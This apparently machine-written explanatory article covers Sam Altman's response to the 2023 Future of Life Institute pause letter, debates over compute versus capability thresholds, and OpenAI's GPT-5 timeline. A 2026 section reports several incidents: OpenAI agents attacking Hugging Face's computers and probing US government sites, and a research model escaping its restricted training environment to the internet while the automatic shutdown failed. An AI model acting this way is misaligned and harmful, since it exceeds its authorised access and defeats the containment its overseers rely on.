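# Sam Altman's response to the 2023 AI pause letter signed by Elon Musk

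## The letter Musk signed and the answer Altman gave

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large risks from technology, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter", which asked artificial intelligence companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was among its best-known signatories. On 13 April 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it lacked technical nuance about where to pause. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5, the expected successor to its newest model. By 2026 both men had publicly backed a slower pace of AI development.

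### OpenAI, GPT-4 and training runs

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and was its biggest initial donor, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Musk left the board in 2018 and later criticised OpenAI for launching a for-profit arm and accepting billions of dollars from Microsoft.

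On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that has learned to produce text from enormous quantities of existing text. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, a Wired article of 29 March 2023, describes GPT-4 as scoring highly on many academic tests but still making trivial mistakes of logic.

Such a model gets most of its abilities in a training run. The developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, has it predict the next piece of a text, and corrects the numbers slightly after each error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so people often use it as a rough measure of a model's power. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*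 pointed out that OpenAI, citing competition and safety, had withheld the figure for GPT-4.

The pause letter was about training runs, but much of Altman's answer was about the work that comes after them. A company can spend months testing a trained model and adjusting its behaviour before anyone outside the company uses it. After the launch, it can give the same model new uses by connecting it to other software, such as a web browser, without training a successor.

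### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) based its case on the claims that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that labs were racing to build ever stronger ones that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. The signatories asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, to automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones, or to build minds that might eventually outnumber and replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They held that such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech leaders", and that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable.

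FLI also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used. "We agree. That point is now," the signatories replied. As evidence that the labs themselves acknowledged the dangers, a footnote cited a mid-March ABC News interview in which Altman admitted to being a little bit scared of the technology.

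The letter's central request was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. In practice, this concerned only the handful of labs able to train such a model. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, refers to "a very small pool of actors". The letter did not define "more powerful".

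The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. The letter did not specify how anyone would verify it, a gap that Kahn noticed on the day the letter reached the press. If the labs would not or could not agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

FLI wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit how the labs applied them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard borrowed from criminal law.

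Alongside this technical work, developers were to help policymakers speed up the building of public institutions. The list of what these should include was long:

- regulators dedicated to AI, with the means to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways of telling real material from synthetic, and of tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm that AI causes
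- public money for research on technical safety
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

FLI conceded in its FAQ that all of that would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped only that companies racing one another would stop during the pause and coordinate on a safer way to proceed, and that the proposal would help to channel political will. On 12 April, the day before Altman spoke at MIT, FLI followed the letter with a set of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

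FLI offered precedents for stopping. The letter's footnotes list human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities) and eugenics as things society had already stopped. The FAQ adds the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

The signatories called for a step back from the race towards larger and less predictable models, not "a pause on AI development in general". They wanted research to continue, but to focus on making existing systems more accurate, secure, transparent and trustworthy. Two days after the letter appeared in the press, FLI specified that products already on sale could stay on sale. OpenAI could therefore have complied in full while continuing to sell and refine GPT-4 throughout the six months.

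### Who wrote it and who signed

Headlines often attributed the letter to Musk, as in Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). Musk signed the letter but did not draft it. By FLI's account, its own staff wrote the text in consultation with the heads of several AI nonprofits and AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign it.

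The physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were among the group that founded FLI in 2014, and both signed the letter. Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI. FLI's list of prominent signatories also includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and a direct competitor of OpenAI.

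Not everyone who signed the letter fully agreed with it. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* reports that Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, signed even though he did not accept everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers. He wanted people to gain some experience with the current models before companies raced to build the next. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked FLI to remove his name a day after adding it.

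The letter bears the date 22 March 2023 but came out a week later. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, writing on 30 March, put its publication on the previous day. The number of signatures then rose quickly:

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,100 | Kahn |
| 30 March 2023 | more than 1,200 | Mathews |
| 14 April 2023 | more than 25,000 | Newsio |
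| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | Future of Life Institute |
| 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

The early totals are the least certain. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, drawing on the Guardian, gives about 1,800 names at the start of April. In its FAQ, dated 31 March, FLI claims that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. Those numbers may be from after 31 March, since FLI kept updating the page, or FLI may have been collecting names faster than it could check and display them.

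Sam Altman never signed the pause letter, but his name appeared on it. Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and pranksters added other people's names. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the press embargo lifted, which made it look as if Altman was calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's vice-president, confirmed to the outlet that both signatures "were fake" and said that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. The false entries also included the rapper Ja Rule and China's president, Xi Jinping.

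### Altman's answer

OpenAI first responded through a spokesperson, Hannah Wong, who told Wired on 29 March that the company had spent more than six months after training GPT-4 working on its safety and alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend). She also said OpenAI was not currently training GPT-5. Altman himself kept fairly quiet. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) mentions a few tweets about the letter and a retweet of his co-founder Greg Brockman, and describes his remarks at MIT as among his only public responses.

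Altman spoke by video at a conference on AI in business on Thursday 13 April. The programme also featured Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Lex Fridman, an AI researcher at MIT who hosts a popular podcast, interviewed Altman and asked him what he thought of the letter.

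Altman began by saying, "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with," and gave GPT-4 as an example. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training the model before releasing it. Gizmodo reported the six months as training time, but Altman said the wait came after training. He thought it important to take that time to study a model's safety, try to understand what was going on and mitigate as much as possible. "So that, I totally agree with," he said, as quoted by Fox News. He also agreed that as capabilities became more serious, "the safety bar has got to increase".

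Altman then criticized the letter, saying it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Newsio and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) both quote him in those words. The shorter version that many people remember, "lacked technical nuance", comes from Business Insider's headline.

Altman then said that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5 at the time. "We are not and won't for some time," he told the audience, and in that sense he found the letter "sort of silly". FLI had removed the reference to GPT-5 before he spoke.

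Altman also complained that the letter had "totally left out" the "other things on top of GPT-4" that OpenAI was doing, which he thought raised "all sorts of safety issues". The Decoder thought he probably meant plugins, a feature OpenAI had announced in March. By default, GPT-4 could draw only on what it had learned in training. SiliconANGLE explained that with a plugin, a developer could give it more information and let it take actions on a user's behalf, and GPT-4 could also compile the code it wrote into a running program.

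Altman closed by saying that caution and "an increasing rigor for safety issues" were really important, but that he did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it".

Asked at the same appearance whether OpenAI would remain transparent, Altman said that it planned to. He defended releasing "deeply imperfect" systems so that people could try them and judge the benefits and dangers. He thought this was worth doing, even though "we do tend to embarrass ourselves in public" and OpenAI has to change course when new data comes in.

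Altman also told the MIT audience that the era of "giant, giant models" was coming to an end, according to *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over* (Musto, 2023). "We'll make them better in other ways," he said.

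## Where a pause should apply

Altman did not offer the MIT audience an alternative to the threshold he objected to. He proposed one a month later, on 16 May 2023, in sworn testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He and FLI disagreed about whether a rule should measure the computation that goes into a model or what the finished model can do.

### A line at GPT-4

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The phrase could mean that a model scores higher on tests, has more parameters, or was trained with more computation. In 2023 these measures mostly rose together, but not reliably enough to base a rule on. FLI added to the ambiguity in its FAQ by restating the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4".

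The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the objection in the same document. It said that, according to most researchers, the total computation in a training run was currently a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to "training runs exceeding some threshold". FLI did not give a number for that threshold. Policy researchers call this a compute threshold, a rule that covers any model trained with more than a set number of operations. Such a rule is practical because a developer has to reserve chips before a run begins, and so knows roughly how much computation it will use. An inspector could also check the figure by counting chips and days.

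The obvious threshold was the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, but OpenAI was keeping that figure secret. A rival lab that wanted to comply would have known how much computation it was using, but not whether that exceeded the limit.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, has since estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations (21 followed by 24 zeros), based on the hardware OpenAI probably used and how long it ran. Epoch rates this figure as low-precision. For some models it lacks even that information and estimates compute from test scores. It uses models with known compute to fit a curve relating compute to score on each test, reads off the compute that a new model's scores imply, and takes the median across tests. When Epoch tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate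 for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high.

That is accurate enough to tell a giant model from a small one, but far too imprecise to enforce a limit at GPT-4's level. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, is 2.2 × 10²⁵, and nobody could tell from those two figures which model had used more. Setting the limit at a round number would at least remove the need to know GPT-4's total. The European Union chose 10²⁵ operations for its AI Act. Epoch still found 22 models that it could not confidently place below that threshold, in addition to 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were above it.

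### What Altman proposed instead

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript of the hearing, contains Altman's fullest account of where he would draw a line. Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what a law should cover. Altman said the easiest way was to set a compute threshold, which lawmakers would have to lower as researchers discovered more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he called "harder to do, but I think more accurate". Lawmakers would list certain abilities, and any model that had them would need a licence.

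When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman wanted to follow up later with a considered answer, but gave two: a model that can persuade, manipulate or influence what a person does or believes, and a model that could help create novel biological agents. The persuasion example has much the same problem as the letter's phrase. Advertisements and GPT-4 could both influence beliefs, so the rule needs some measure of how much influence is too much. Help with biological agents is easier to recognise, though a regulator would still have to decide how much help counts.

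Altman had been more concrete with Senator John Kennedy, who asked each witness for two or three reforms. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It was not meant for what existing models could do, so OpenAI's products at the time would not have needed one.

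Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted the rules to apply to particular uses rather than to compute or capability, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Hirono doubted this would work for a general-purpose system, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

Late in the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley brought up the pause letter and asked whether Altman would stop development for six months or longer. Altman said that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He said the important things were audits, red teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He did not know what would happen after the six months, and wondered whether everyone would pause for another six. He wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used for GPT-4 rather than have a "calendar-clock pause".

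Altman's question about what comes next was partly fair, because FLI had admitted that the wider programme would take more than six months and had set no condition for starting again. But the signatories had said the time was for writing shared safety protocols and having outsiders audit them.

Altman's own proposal also has a gap, because a developer cannot test a model before training it. The developer can test the previous model, or a smaller version of the new one, and try to predict the rest, but it will mostly learn that it has crossed a capability threshold only after doing so. Compute is a cruder measure, but it is available in advance. A law could use compute to determine which projects an inspector visits, and capability tests to determine what the developer may do next.

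### How GPT-5 overtook a bigger model

Altman complained that the signatories had ignored the work "on top of GPT-4". Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's models after 2023 allow a fair test of that complaint.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.8 times |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations | 3 times |
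| GPT-5 | no figure, but probably less than GPT-4.5 | probably under 3 times |

Every earlier numbered GPT had used far more compute than the one before it, typically about 100 times as much for each whole number. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's break from this pattern to post-training, the training that follows a model's long initial stage of learning to predict text. Until recently, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute on that initial stage, called pre-training, as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques, used in reasoning models, that made extra post-training much more effective. Epoch thinks these techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

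Epoch illustrates this with hypothetical costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the newer techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would achieve the same overall performance. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine.

If compute falls in proportion to cost, a developer could match GPT-4.5 with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of what GPT-4 took. A rule drawn at GPT-4's compute would not have covered that model, even though it would be "more powerful than GPT-4" on any ordinary reading. This holds unless Epoch's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is at least three times too low. The tenfold saving is less certain, since Epoch calls it a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies from one test to another.

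GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A compute threshold set between the two would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was much larger. Epoch AI cites a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a human. GPT-5's limit was 25 times GPT-4's.

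An earlier case may have occurred at a rival company. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is an outsider's opinion of what OpenAI thought, so it is weaker evidence than the test results.

Tools are a separate problem because adding them to a model requires no training. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the letter, told the senators about Auto-GPT, which outside programmers built within weeks of OpenAI's plugins. It gave a language model access to the internet and the ability to write source code. Marcus said it frightened him, and he wanted an external agency to be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before anyone released such a product. A limit on training runs would not have applied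 to Auto-GPT, but a capability threshold might have, provided that testers tried the model with its tools attached.

Altman was right that a limit on large training runs leaves out much of what makes a system powerful. He was less right about the proposed six-month pause, because the techniques that broke the link between compute and capability appeared about a year after it would have ended. FLI had also claimed only that compute was "currently" a good proxy. A compute threshold would probably have been adequate for a short pause in 2023, but as a permanent law it would have become less effective over time unless somebody kept lowering it.

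The signatories wanted labs to spend the pause making existing systems more accurate, reliable and aligned, and much of that work is post-training. Awkwardly for FLI, a pause could therefore have sped up the methods that later let smaller models overtake bigger ones. Developers can also make a small model's training compute harder to count by training it on data generated by a larger model. Epoch asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

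OpenAI was the company doing the work on top of GPT-4. If the signatories had overlooked "all sorts of safety issues" there, the remedy would have been to widen the pause to cover that work rather than leave it alone.

### Training and release

Altman told both an MIT audience and the Senate that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, and he cited this as evidence of caution. The wait delayed the release of one model, but OpenAI remained free to train others in the meantime. A company can delay a release for as long as it likes without slowing its next training run.

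Whether it matters more to pause training or release depends on where the danger lies. Delaying a release protects the public from a faulty product and gives testers time to find the faults. It does little about a model that causes harm while still inside the company, or about developers racing to train its successor. Marcus signed the letter, but his position on this point was closer to Altman's than to the letter's. He told Hawley that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally" and that the moratorium to focus on was one on deployment. He wanted companies to have a good safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before their products reached something like 100 million people.

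The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) best reply to the "technical nuance" objection was the February 2023 OpenAI statement quoted in its letter. In that statement, OpenAI suggested independent review and a limit on the growth of compute. Both steps apply to training, before there is anything to release, and the second uses the same crude measure that FLI later suggested. It is hard to argue that FLI was technically naive to apply the pause to training when OpenAI had suggested steps at the same stage a month earlier.

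The match is not perfect, because slower growth is not a stop and "may be important" is not a commitment. But timing was still a large part of the disagreement. FLI thought the time to pause had come. Altman told Hawley he expected that OpenAI would at times find something it did not understand and really need to pause, "but we don't see that yet". He saw nothing to suggest that training the next model would itself be dangerous, let alone deploying it, though he added that this "may happen".

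### Critics who wanted another target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger of losing control of AI, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* on 29 March 2023 that the moratorium on large training runs should be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He believed that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and that six months to write safety protocols therefore could not be enough.

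Yudkowsky's proposal is more careful about compute than the letter. He wanted to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Altman made the same point about improving algorithms to Ossoff seven weeks later. The difficulty is enforcement. Yudkowsky accepted that states would have to track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Someone who shares his estimate of the danger may accept those measures, but few others will.

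Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected for nearly the opposite reason. She had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It is the first work cited in the letter's footnotes. On 31 March 2023, the four published a statement rejecting FLI's use of the paper. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from existing harms: exploited workers, data taken without consent, and synthetic text polluting the information people rely on. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their systems' training data and answer for the results.

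FLI replied in its FAQ that it too was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of power, that it had supported rules against them, and that the two sets of concerns were not mutually exclusive. The concerns are compatible, but the pause would not have addressed Gebru's, because it allowed every existing product to stay on the market. Her group's objection weakens the case for the pause more than Altman's does, because refining the threshold would not resolve it.

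### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

Altman had said such an occasion might come, and it did three years later. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules.

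OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that immediately after the attack the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then gradually restored the work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The two weeks had ended by the time of the announcement, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

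Both sides of the 2023 argument could find support in this pause. OpenAI halted training, as the signatories had asked, rather than just holding back a product. But the pause was triggered partly by a capability threshold, and it applied to post-training, which a limit on giant pre-training runs would not have covered.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing individual runs. If monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they had to pause the run immediately (Fortune, 2026). The monitoring covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for all models "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. Like the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", this threshold compares a model with an existing one. It is easier to apply inside OpenAI, where staff can test both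 models, than it would be outside.

The arrangements failed within weeks. On 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment and reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

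This time OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It announced the halt on 25 September and set no end date. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again. This was the kind of conditional stop that Altman had described to Hawley. OpenAI made the decision itself and would judge when the condition was met, whereas the signatories had wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every major lab.

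On 28 September, days after announcing the halt, OpenAI separately held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a trait OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

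## Whether OpenAI was training GPT-5

Altman also complained at MIT that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. He said it was not. He was right about the earlier version, and nothing that has come out since contradicts his denial, but the denial was narrower than it seemed.

### The phrase FLI deleted

Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted the letter as asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". The published letter does not contain those words. Late on 29 March 2023, Wired added a note explaining that an earlier draft of the letter had contained an error and that it had updated the story to reflect the final version. The note does not identify the error, but it was most likely the phrase about GPT-5, since Wired added OpenAI's denial in the same update.

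FLI had therefore dropped the claim at least two weeks before Altman spoke. He did say he meant an earlier version, and Digital Trends reported that FLI had since updated the text. But he called the letter "sort of silly" because of the deleted claim, and a listener could easily have thought he was judging the version people were still signing.

The deletion barely changed FLI's request to OpenAI, which covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, whether or not training had already begun. If OpenAI was not training such a system and had no plans to, it could have agreed to the six-month pause with little disruption. Altman corrected a mistake about OpenAI but did not say whether it would accept the pause.

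### What OpenAI said in 2023

OpenAI denied that it was training GPT-5 four times in about ten weeks.

| Date in 2023 | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Hannah Wong, spokesperson | OpenAI is not currently training GPT-5 | *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* |
| 13 April | Altman, at MIT | "We are not and won't for some time" | SiliconANGLE |
| 16 May | Altman, under oath in the Senate | OpenAI is not training "what will be GPT-5" and has no plans to in the next six months | Senate Judiciary Committee |
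| Early June | Altman, at an Economic Times event in India | "We are nowhere close to it" | The Decoder |

The Senate statement is the most exact, and the one that would have hurt Altman most if he had known it was false. It is also narrowly worded, since a company that is not training "what will be GPT-5" may still be doing research for it, collecting data, carrying out trial runs or training something else. Altman described some of this early work in India, saying OpenAI was looking at new ideas that it thought GPT-5 would need but was not yet ready to start on the model itself.

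There was little evidence against him. In February 2023, before GPT-4 was released, the bank Morgan Stanley claimed that training of GPT-5 had begun. According to The Decoder, the bank based this on Nvidia's financial data about sales of graphics cards, the chips on which AI companies train their models. Sales figures can't show which model is running on the chips, or whether the buyer is using them to train a model or to answer ChatGPT users' questions. Other talk about OpenAI's schedule was no more reliable. Digital Trends reported that GPT-4.5 was officially due later in 2023, but it came out in 2025.

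In *What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?*, Gary Marcus, a critic who had signed the letter and sat beside Altman at the Senate hearing, considered why OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5. He thought a shortage of money was unlikely, because OpenAI had just raised $10 billion and could have paid for even a $500 million run. He found it more plausible that the model would have cost too much to train or run. His own guess was that OpenAI had already done some tests, disliked the results, and decided that a merely bigger GPT-4 would disappoint people.

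OpenAI did have another model in development that spring. In October 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that engineers had begun work on a model code-named Arrakis around the time ChatGPT became a sensation in late 2022. OpenAI wanted Arrakis to make the chatbot cheaper to run. It also hoped to show Microsoft, with which it was finalizing a $10 billion deal, that it could produce large models in quick succession. OpenAI had scrapped the launch by mid-2023 because Arrakis was less efficient than expected.

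Altman's denial is compatible with all of this. Arrakis was reportedly meant to be efficient, as Meyer (2023) stressed, so the pause might not have covered it. But "we are not training GPT-5" did not mean that OpenAI had stopped building new models.

### When the large runs began

The first public confirmation that OpenAI was working on GPT-5 came on 13 November 2023, in Altman's interview with the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023) summarises the interview. With three days left of the six months he had mentioned to the Senate, Altman still spoke of training the model as something in the future. Futurism's *Moar Parameters* quotes him as saying of its abilities, "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game for us."

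On 28 May 2024, just over a year after the Senate hearing, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". It did not name the model.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 December 2024 that the GPT-5 project, code-named Orion, was behind schedule. Microsoft had expected to see the model by the middle of 2024. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the newspaper's sources described at least two large training runs, each of which took months and produced a weaker model than researchers had hoped for. TechSpot's account of the report adds that the first run went more slowly than expected, which suggested that a full-scale run would take an extremely long time and cost even more.

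The Journal also reported in December 2024 that the project had been going for more than 18 months, which means it started in June 2023 or earlier. OpenAI was therefore probably already working on Orion, or about to begin, when Altman told his audience in India that it was "nowhere close" to GPT-5.

OpenAI staff later gave a similar chronology in a video about GPT-4.5, as Orion was called when it was eventually released. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the video, quotes them as saying that they had started the project "basically two years ago or so", about a year before the training run. GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025, so the project would have started in early 2023, close to when FLI published the letter. A training run a year later would fit OpenAI's May 2024 announcement. These dates could be off by several months.

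The staff also said they had known a big new cluster of chips was coming online. This may be the simplest explanation of why Altman could be so definite in 2023, since OpenAI was preparing a training run for hardware it did not yet have.

Reports of trial runs come closest to contradicting Altman. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the staff in the video as saying they did "a number of very large de-risking runs", which are rehearsals to expose problems before the main run. Gizchina's *OpenAI Delays GPT-5 Release* (2024) dates one test phase for GPT-5 to mid-2023, within the period when Altman had told the Senate no training was planned. However, it calls this test Arrakis, which is hard to reconcile with The Information's earlier report that OpenAI had begun Arrakis in 2022 and abandoned its launch by mid-2023.

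Even if OpenAI did carry out a trial training run that summer, Altman could have argued that the resulting model was never going to be GPT-5. That would have been a fair defence of his words, but it would have done little to reassure anyone who worried about what a very large run might produce.

His prediction at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending has proved less accurate than his denial. At about that time, OpenAI was starting work on a model that would need more computing power than any one of its clusters could supply. The model took hundreds of people and, in the staff's words, "almost all of OpenAI's effort". When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, nearly 28 months after the MIT event, Altman was still describing relentless scaling as necessary to stay ahead, according to Fortune (2025).

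### What counted as GPT-5

The Journal's sources knew Orion as GPT-5. In February 2025 Altman announced that Orion would go on sale as GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 would instead be a system combining the GPT series with OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1 and o3. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*, recalls that Altman had been vague about the name a year earlier, when he spoke of "a GPT-5-like model called that, or not called that".

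This makes it hard for the 2023 denials to be false. If OpenAI had started Orion's main training run in April 2023, on the day Altman spoke at MIT, his statement would have misled everyone who heard it but still have been literally true, because Orion never became GPT-5. The dates of the large training runs are a better test of what he said than the product names, and the dates support him.

The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (2023), published the day after the MIT event, describes a "fallacy of version numbers", the belief that each new number marks a definite and regular step in ability. Phone makers have taught customers to think this way, although the numbers are mostly marketing. People who think this way about AI will take "no GPT-5" to mean "no progress". Yet OpenAI was already extending GPT-4 by connecting it to the internet, was no doubt optimising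 it, and might release a GPT-4.5 first, as it had released GPT-3.5 before GPT-4. The article concludes that people should argue about what the systems can and cannot do. Gizmodo took up the point and called Altman's reply to the letter "something of a non-answer".

The prediction about GPT-4.5 proved correct. The comparison with phones is less exact, because inside OpenAI the version numbers tracked scale. In Lockwood's quotations from the video, staff say they followed a convention of increasing scale a hundredfold between whole numbers.

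That convention further weakens Altman's assurance. OpenAI could have trained a model at ten times the scale of GPT-4 and, under the convention, had no reason to call it GPT-5, even though the proposed pause was plainly meant to cover such a model.

### Six months without a pause

Counted from the letter's date, 22 March 2023, the six months ended on 22 September, which the Future of Life Institute marked with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 during a period that lasted until mid-November, and the main run seems to have started in the spring of 2024. By its own account, then, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during the proposed pause or for months afterwards.

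Hardly anyone thought of it as a pause. Axios's headline that day was *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) wrote that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster since the letter. Anthony Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director, told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" that a summit planned by the British government was now the best chance of slowing development.

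FLI had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable". OpenAI's statements were public, but they only described what the company was doing and intended to do. "We don't have plans" is not a promise, so Altman could have changed the plans the following week without breaking his word.

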